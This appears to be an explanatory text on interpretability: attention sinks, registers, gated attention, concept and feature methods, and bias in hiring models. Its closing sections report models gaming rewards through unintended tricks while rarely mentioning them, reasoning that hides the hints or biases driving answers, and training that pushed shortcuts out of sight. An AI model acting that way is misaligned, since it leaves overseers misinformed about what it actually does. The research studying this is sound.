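Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ it can see, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$$

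Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. The weights are always positive and add up to one.

Suppose an attention head helps with apostrophes, and the text so far is five tokens with no apostrophe. The head should add nothing, so its ideal output is 0. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number: 0 for the first token, then 4, −2, 6 and 3.

| Scores | Weights | Output |
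|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 each | 2.2 |
| −10, −10, −10, −10, −10 | 0.2 each | 2.2 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.974 for the first token, 0.007 for each of the others | 0.07 |

An attention head can't bring its output close to 0 by lowering all its scores equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The output gets close to 0 only when nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value is close to 0. A heat map of the weights then shows 97% on the first token, even though that token contributes almost nothing to the output.

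### Bright spots in image backgrounds

A vision transformer has one token for each patch of an image, plus a class token whose final vector represents the whole image. Developers often draw the attention from the class token to the patches as a heat map. In DINO, a model trained on unlabelled photographs, these maps follow objects so well that a program called LOST can use the model to locate objects without labels. DINO's successor, DINOv2, did well on other tasks but poorly with LOST.

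Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly in plain background areas. They found similar spots in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions. In the largest DINOv2 model, the spots matched the roughly 2% of patch tokens whose norm, or vector length, was about ten times the usual value. These tokens first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 models had them.

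To find out what the high-norm tokens contained, the researchers trained probes, simple linear models that predict something from a single token's final vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The image's ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
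| The type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |

The high-norm tokens had lost information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. They tended to occur on patches that looked like neighbouring patches. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens as storage. This would explain the trouble with LOST, which needs accurate local information.

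To remedy this, they gave the model extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Training sets the registers' starting values, and the developer discards them at the output. A single register removed the visible spots, but the researchers normally used four, which added less than 2% to the computation. In the retrained models, patch tokens no longer had extreme norms, and in DINOv2 the registers had large norms instead. The table shows how often LOST located an object correctly on PASCAL VOC 2007.

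| Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |

Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the original DINO, which scores 61.9%. OpenCLIP got slightly worse with registers, probably because the spots had not been affecting LOST. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the attention values, and the spots appeared only in the queries and keys. The matrix that produces the values had filtered them out, as happened with the first token in the apostrophe example.

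Darcet and colleagues also found that the high-norm tokens in the published DINOv2 formed vertical stripes when added up over many images. The fault was in the training code, which had shrunk a 16×16 grid of position information to 7×7 without antialiasing, the same omission that added noise to the pictures for the defect detector. Adding antialiasing removed the stripes but not the high-norm tokens.

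### Registers without retraining

Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) looked for the units that create the high-norm tokens. In one OpenCLIP model, the large norms appeared right after the sixth layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten units in that block were consistently very active on the affected patches.

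The researchers confirmed that such units were responsible by intervening on them. They took each unit's highest activation, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the unit to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and they could arrange several high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random units had little effect.

The repair uses the same procedure but sends the activation to an extra blank token outside the image. It raised DINOv2's score with LOST from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score again hardly changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%. Setting the units to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so a developer who deleted the high-norm tokens as noise would damage the model.

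The repair can also make a heat map more useful for debugging. Jiang and colleagues applied it to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model's average benchmark score stayed at 46.2. Before the repair, the language model had also attended to the high-norm tokens. Without them, the map for a question about the man closest to the camera showed the model attending to the wrong place.

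Cleaner attention maps are not always more accurate. In a test that used the maps to separate objects from the background, DINOv2 trained with registers labelled more pixels correctly than the original model (91.4% against 87.6%), but its outlines overlapped less with the true ones (33.9% against 38.3%).

### The claims about registers, reassessed

Darcet and colleagues did most of their analysis on the largest DINOv2 model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis and extended it to smaller standard models and to Swin and PVT, two designs that process an image at several resolutions.

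| Claim from 2023 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bright spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | Holds for the largest DINOv2. The next size down has bright spots on tokens with ordinary norms |
| High-norm tokens appear in large models | Confirmed, but small OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models have them too |
| They appear on patches that resemble their neighbours | Confirmed for three standard models. The link is weak in Swin and absent in PVT |
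| They hold little local information and much global information | Confirmed for the largest DINOv2. Results for other models are mixed |
| Registers remove the spots without lowering accuracy | Confirmed for DINOv2, the only one of these models with a public version that has registers |

The fourth claim held up worst. In small OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, high-norm tokens did predict the image's class about ten percentage points more accurately than ordinary tokens. But in the small OpenCLIP, they also predicted their own exact position slightly more accurately. In Swin, their pixels could be reconstructed from them better than from ordinary tokens. In PVT, they were worse at predicting the class but predicted their position with 100% accuracy. A probe could get that perfect score without reading any stored position if PVT's high-norm tokens always appeared in the same place.

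Registers raised DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in all four model sizes tested. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm spots in the feature maps of the two smallest models, yet these models gained about as much as the larger ones. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from something other than removing the spots.

The comparison also defined the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers in every model, even in models with no extreme tokens. The same problem affects a newer result that seems to contradict the storage theory. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) reported that high-norm tokens mostly represent texture and background. It examined the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms in the eighth layer of the small DINOv2. These were probably ordinary background tokens,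 so the result is weak evidence about the extreme tokens in larger models.

### Attention sinks in language models

Language models have a similar pattern at the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that gets a very large share of the attention but carries little information. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads. Sinks also appear when the input is a string of random tokens (*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, 2026), so the meaning of the text can't be the cause.

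The same tokens usually have massive activations, which are a few numbers in the token's vector that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* found that the first token's norm and the attention it receives both jump at around the second layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how one leads to the other:

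1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer transforms it in the same way whatever the rest of the text is.
2. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies enormously, but only in a few positions of the vector.
3. Each later block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the huge numbers remain until a block near the end cancels them.
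4. Before each attention step, normalisation rescales the vector to a fixed length. The huge numbers take up nearly all of that length.
5. The first token therefore has almost the same key in every text, and training can give a head queries that match it.

Two different tokens with the vectors (3000, 2, −1, 1) and (3000, −5, 4, 0) illustrate the fourth step. Rescaling both vectors to length 2 turns each into (2, 0, 0, 0), to within 0.004 in each coordinate, which removes almost all of the difference between them.

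In the seven models tested, at least 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the input. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their starting values, much like the under-trained tokens that cause glitches.

Massive activations can cause sinks, but sinks can also form without them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their normalisation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

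| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Each number squashed separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third version had the most sinks, even though its largest activation was only 4% of the standard model's. Developers can therefore remove massive activations, which make it harder to store a model in low-precision numbers, without removing the sinks.

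### Gated attention

A head would not need a sink if it could simply output nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, made this possible by multiplying the head's output $Y$ by a gate:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

$X$ is the current token's vector, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The operation $\odot$ multiplies each number in $Y$ by its own gate. In the apostrophe example, a gate of 0.03 would reduce the unwanted output of 2.2 to 0.07 without moving any attention to the first token.

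The researchers tested over 30 variants of a model with 15 billion parameters. The table shows some of them, with the largest activation averaged over the layers.

| Variant | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gates on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
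| Gates on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Gating the values removed most of the massive activations but left a large attention sink. Each value's gate depends on the token that supplies the value, so it can't close just because the value is irrelevant to the current token. The head therefore still uses a sink for attention weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant values.

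Most of the improvement in perplexity doesn't depend on removing the sinks, so it doesn't show that they had been holding the model back. Gating the values gave over three quarters of the full gain but left a sink of 29.7%. The gates that could not go below 0.5 gave nearly half of the full gain and left the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute a wider range of functions.

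Sinks may do more harm in long texts. At 32,000 tokens, a length both models had trained on, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-context test and the ungated one 79.5. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how the models encode positions, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suggest that the ungated model depends on its sinks to regulate attention and that the sinks adapt poorly to the new encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

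### Are sinks a fault?

Su and colleagues think attention sinks make models harder to interpret and worsen hallucinations, and that attention spent on uninformative tokens limits what a model can do. But *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need sinks for some tasks.

In Ran-Milo's task, each sequence has one trigger token. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far except the first, which is a fixed marker without content. It has to output zero at every other position. Attention heads in real language models behave similarly. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code but mostly attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

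The theorem for a single attention layer states that if the model's worst error is small enough, then with high probability

$$\alpha_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ other than the trigger and the first token itself. Here $\alpha_{i,1}$ is the weight on the first token, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the model puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the output has to be zero. Those tokens' values must then be close to zero. They can't cancel each other out, because the output also has to be zero for shorter sequences that contain fewer of them. But the model uses the same values to compute the average at the trigger, which it can't do if they are close to zero. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, whose value can be close to zero because it has no content.

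Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't make the weights add up to one. As predicted, small models trained on sequences of 16 tokens developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers models made only of attention layers, on an artificial task. For models with several layers, it guarantees a sink at some position in at least one layer, and some heads in the experiments had none. It doesn't apply to gated attention, so it is compatible with the gating results. It suggests that penalising attention to the first token is a poor fix, because training may create a sink somewhere else. The 20% drop in OpenCLIP's accuracy is a similar warning from image models.

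Other evidence suggests that sinks follow from what the model has to do. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained tiny models of about a million parameters to look up a value in a sequence. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the models also had to predict every token along the way, but only 4.9% when they just had to give the final answer. The models found the right value about equally often in both cases, 32.0% and 33.3% of the time, though picking a value from the sequence at random would score 25%. Across runs that predicted every token, the sink ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so one training run is a poor basis for judging a fix.

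A drop in attention sinks can be a sign of poor training. When Sun and colleagues set the learning rate too low, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 18.6% and perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5.

A sink is a workaround for the rule that attention weights add up to one, and is not usually a fault that makes the model predict wrongly or for the wrong reason. A designer who wants to avoid its side effects has to change that rule or add a gate. Gated attention is already in production models, including Kimi K3, which accepts a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks. Adding a gate doesn't guarantee a reduction in sinks. In Rizwan and colleagues' own small models, the average gate value was 0.686, compared with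 0.116 in the large gated model, and the effect on sinks was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Attention weight is not importance

A token adds its weight times its value, $\alpha_jv_j$, to a head's output, but an attention map shows only the weight. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2, while a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) uses this to explain why changing the very large weights BERT gives to the marker that separates two sentences doesn't affect its predictions of missing words. The marker's value vectors may be very small.

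Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before the term "attention sink" existed. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) proposed that, to count as an explanation, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and different weights should lead to different predictions. For one negative film review, the correlation with gradients was only 0.29, and a very different set of weights gave nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that attention can be a faithful explanation in certain cases. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that an explanation should also show whether a word counted for or against the prediction, which softmax weights can't show by themselves because they are never negative.

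Better measures take the value vectors into account. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines the attention weight with the size of the value vector and how well its direction matches the head's output. When the researchers removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest, the combined measure predicted the damage better than raw attention did for every model and dataset tested.

A simpler precaution is to leave the sinks out of the map. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends this for the translation model NLLB-200, whose sinks are language tags and punctuation marks rather than the first token. But if the developer then rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, a head that contributes almost nothing can appear important. In the apostrophe example, the other four tokens would get 25% each, although together they add only 0.07 to the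 output.

Intervention tests also need care here. If a developer blocks all attention to the first token, the output may degrade badly whatever that token is. Rizwan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model's perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of its memory. This shows that the model needs a sink, but not that it relies on the word in that position. To test the word, the developer can replace it with another, since almost any token becomes a sink when it comes first. If the prediction stays the same, the word probably didn't matter, even if it looked bright on the map.

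## Biased and wrong outputs: internal features and stated reasoning

A heat map can highlight the name on a CV, but it can't show whether the hiring model inferred sex, race or age from that name. Developers therefore search the model's activations for features that represent these attributes. With a language model, they can also read the stated reasoning that comes before the answer.

### Testing for a named concept

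Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The developer names a concept and supplies examples of it. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the developer takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
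3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept direction $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along $v$.

If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score, the sensitivity for one photograph is

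$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs $X$ for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X: S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

A high TCAV score shows that a concept consistently raises the model's score for a class, but not by how much, because TCAV counts only the sign of each effect. If stripes raise the zebra score by a trivial amount in all of 100 photographs, TCAV is 1. If they raise it a lot in 60 and lower it slightly in 40, TCAV is 0.6.

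Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

In two widely used image networks, the method confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although the labels included neither sex nor race. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that the networks associated dumbbells with arms.

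A concept direction captures whatever its examples have in common, which may be more than the developer intended. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. If the pictures that define "female" often show kitchens, the apron result may be partly due to kitchens. The developer can check by comparing how well the network recognises aprons on men and on women in similar settings.

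Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a given feature they could measure. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data with different shares of wrong captions. They then removed the captions from the test photographs, which would make a network less accurate if it had relied on them. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but for cucumbers their reliance on the picture varied. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty crowd workers who saw heat maps of such networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

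TCAV can also help explain a known error. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases one grade too high. For mild cases, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of the higher grade. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight when grading mild cases.

### Features that nobody named in advance

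TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. An alternative is to inspect the network's neurons one by one and see what each responds to. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

A small example shows how such mixtures could arise. Suppose two neurons have to represent three ideas, of which usually only one is present. The network can give the ideas the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The first neuron then has the same activation for the second and third ideas, so a developer who looks only at that neuron can't tell them apart, but one who looks at the directions can.

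A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns such directions from the model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|$$

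The second term makes the autoencoder use few features at a time. In the example, the activations (−1, 1.732) are twice the second direction. They are also the sum of the first direction, three times the second and the third, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The total activity is 2 when only the second direction is used and 5 when all three are, so the penalty favours the description with a single idea. People can then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

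### Nurses and professors

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to remove a shortcut from a classifier without any data that could expose it. They trained the classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that recognised only gender would still pass a held-out test from the same source, as in the example of the cows on grass.

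The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy by using a version of integrated gradients to predict the effect of setting the feature's activation to zero. They selected 67 features, looked at the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task. One of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then set the activations of all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

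| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the middle column. Retraining on the same biased biographies still brought the repaired classifier close to one trained on balanced data. Most of the gender information was gone, so the classifier had to learn from the information that remained.

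Removing neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them using the balanced data, which a developer in this situation would not have. They could interpret hardly any of the neurons, so they removed the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender in that data.

Irrelevant features were easier to identify in this experiment than in real debugging, because Marks and colleagues had planted the shortcut themselves and knew what such a feature might look like. Gender is also easy to recognise and plainly irrelevant to the job. A developer might find it harder to decide whether a feature for university towns belongs in a classifier of professors.

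### Where simpler tools do as well

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so critics have asked whether they do better than probes, the simple linear models that TCAV also uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read autoencoder features with probes that read the raw activations. Across over 100 datasets, the features gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should favour them, such as few examples, wrong labels and shifted test data.

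Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful requests. Ordinary probes also worked on kinds of request absent from their training data, while probes on a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on those requests. By December 2025, the team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems with measurable results, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

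Features can also fail because of the text the autoencoder was trained on. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found using chat conversations, but that did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. They warn that an autoencoder trained on data in which gender and profession always go together might merge the two into one feature. Removing that feature to correct the bias would then also damage the classifier. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on general text, which presumably helped keep the two separate.

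These comparisons mostly concern concepts the developer already has labels for. A probe for gender needs examples labelled by gender, so somebody must first suspect that gender is involved. Marks and colleagues used no such labels to choose their 55 features. Autoencoders are therefore more useful for discovering an unexpected fault than for detecting a familiar one.

### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

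Some researchers have returned to studying individual neurons, using language models to describe what each one responds to. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce released a tool that uses these descriptions to group the neurons most active on a prompt, and lets the user suppress them. In its best-known example, Llama 3.1 8B answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The active neurons included groups related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. When these neurons were suppressed, the model answered correctly.

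Suppressing the neurons shows that they contributed to the error, but the "September 11" and "Bible verses" explanations predict different mistakes. If associations with the attacks cause the error, the model should compare 5.8 and 5.11 correctly, but if associations with verse numbers cause it, the model should get that comparison wrong too. A developer can test this by asking the model to compare the two numbers, without opening the tool again.

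A user who commented on the founders' letter, *Introducing Transluce*, fixed another error in the same way. Llama answered zero when asked how many "rs" are in "berry". The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, which suggested that the model was interpreting "Rs" as rupees. When the user suppressed those groups, Llama answered two. This is a single prompt, and rewording the question to ask about "the letter r" would have been a useful check.

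### The dispute over neurons

Such tools are useful only if most neurons have a meaning that a person can grasp. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that they do. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

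Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models. One neuron, for example, responded to texts about the *Titanic* and also seemed to respond to unrelated ones. In many of the unrelated texts, the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, though, and depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on how broad a single "job" can be. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

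In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Each contribution is easy to interpret, but a developer who switched this neuron off to correct an answer about software might also affect answers about the Bible.

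The number of neurons is another obstacle, because a developer who can read each neuron in a large model may still have far too many to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few matter at a time. In one model, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons selected for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

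Neurons have had mixed results on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also worked about as well as directions found by training for changing a model's behaviour. This makes them an easy place to start, since they need neither an autoencoder nor labels. Neurons failed in the nurse classifier, but that model was much smaller and older, so the failure is weak evidence of how they would do in a current one.

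### Bias in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a bias that is easy to miss with simple tests. They gave language models the same CVs under names that suggested different races (Black or White) and genders (male or female), and asked whether to offer the candidate an interview. This is an intervention test because only the name changes, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

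All the prompts included an instruction against discrimination. When the prompts were short and artificial, this instruction kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. The table shows the racial gap in interview rates for commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

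| Prompt | Form of answer | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6–9 percentage points |
| With details about Meta | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| The same, accepting only the top 10% of candidates | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returns |

Across all models and prompts, the gaps reached 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture left gaps of similar size, which suggests that those phrases did not cause the bias. The results in the other rows could not be predicted from the first, so a developer who tests only a short prompt may wrongly conclude that a model is fair.

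Removing the names doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers replaced them with membership of a college's alumni network, open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in four open models. They ran short invented scenarios through each model and averaged the activations for each group. If $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the averages for two groups in one layer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each activation, the direction $u$ is

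$$u\propto\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma}$$

scaled to length 1. They then moved every activation vector $a$ to the midpoint $m$ between the groups:

$$m=\tfrac12\,(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u),\qquad a'=a-(a\cdot u-m)\,u$$

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, every CV is given the value 2. Setting the value to zero would also erase the difference, but zero may be far from the model's usual values. In early trials, that simpler method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

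Moving the activations to the midpoint reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked for college affiliations, even though the researchers had found the directions using only explicit information such as names. This is evidence that the model was inferring race from the college rather than responding to prestige or location.

Editing the activations lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The hiring scenarios covered only two races and two genders, and most had no detailed job description. A company that uses a model through a commercial interface can run the name test but usually can't edit the activations.

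*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to test such edits thoroughly. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Adding together two directions that each worked for one task could steer the model towards a third, unrelated task. A direction that represents gender at one strength may therefore do something else at another. Karvonen and Marks partly address this by keeping activations within the normal range and measuring the effect on general ability.

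### Reasons that the model leaves out

The hiring study also checked whether a person reading the models' stated reasoning would have noticed the bias. In the settings where three commercial models showed a significant gap, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Again, they found no mention of either in its reasoning. Some of these changes may be chance, since small differences in a prompt can tip a close decision. But chance alone would tip decisions both ways, and Black and female candidates had interview rates 10–11% higher in this setting.

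Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed the same problem in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted a cue in the prompt, such as by arranging the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) for the next question and wrote plausible arguments for it, without mentioning the pattern. Cues that pointed to wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of reasoning task. On questions about social stereotypes, the models also justified stereotyped answers by citing other details from the text.

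Newer models train extensively on reasoning before they answer, which might have made their text more faithful, meaning closer to what actually determines the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. They then took the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and counted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

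$$P(\text{reasoning mentions the hint}\mid\text{answer switches to the hint})$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in six environments where an unintended trick earned the maximum score. The models learned to use the trick on over 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

### What happens when training penalises the text

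When a model's reasoning reveals that it is taking shortcuts, a developer may be tempted to train it to stop writing about them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects of such training in a small run that was not part of any released model. The run penalised shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended, and the penalty accidentally took the written reasoning into account.

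| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

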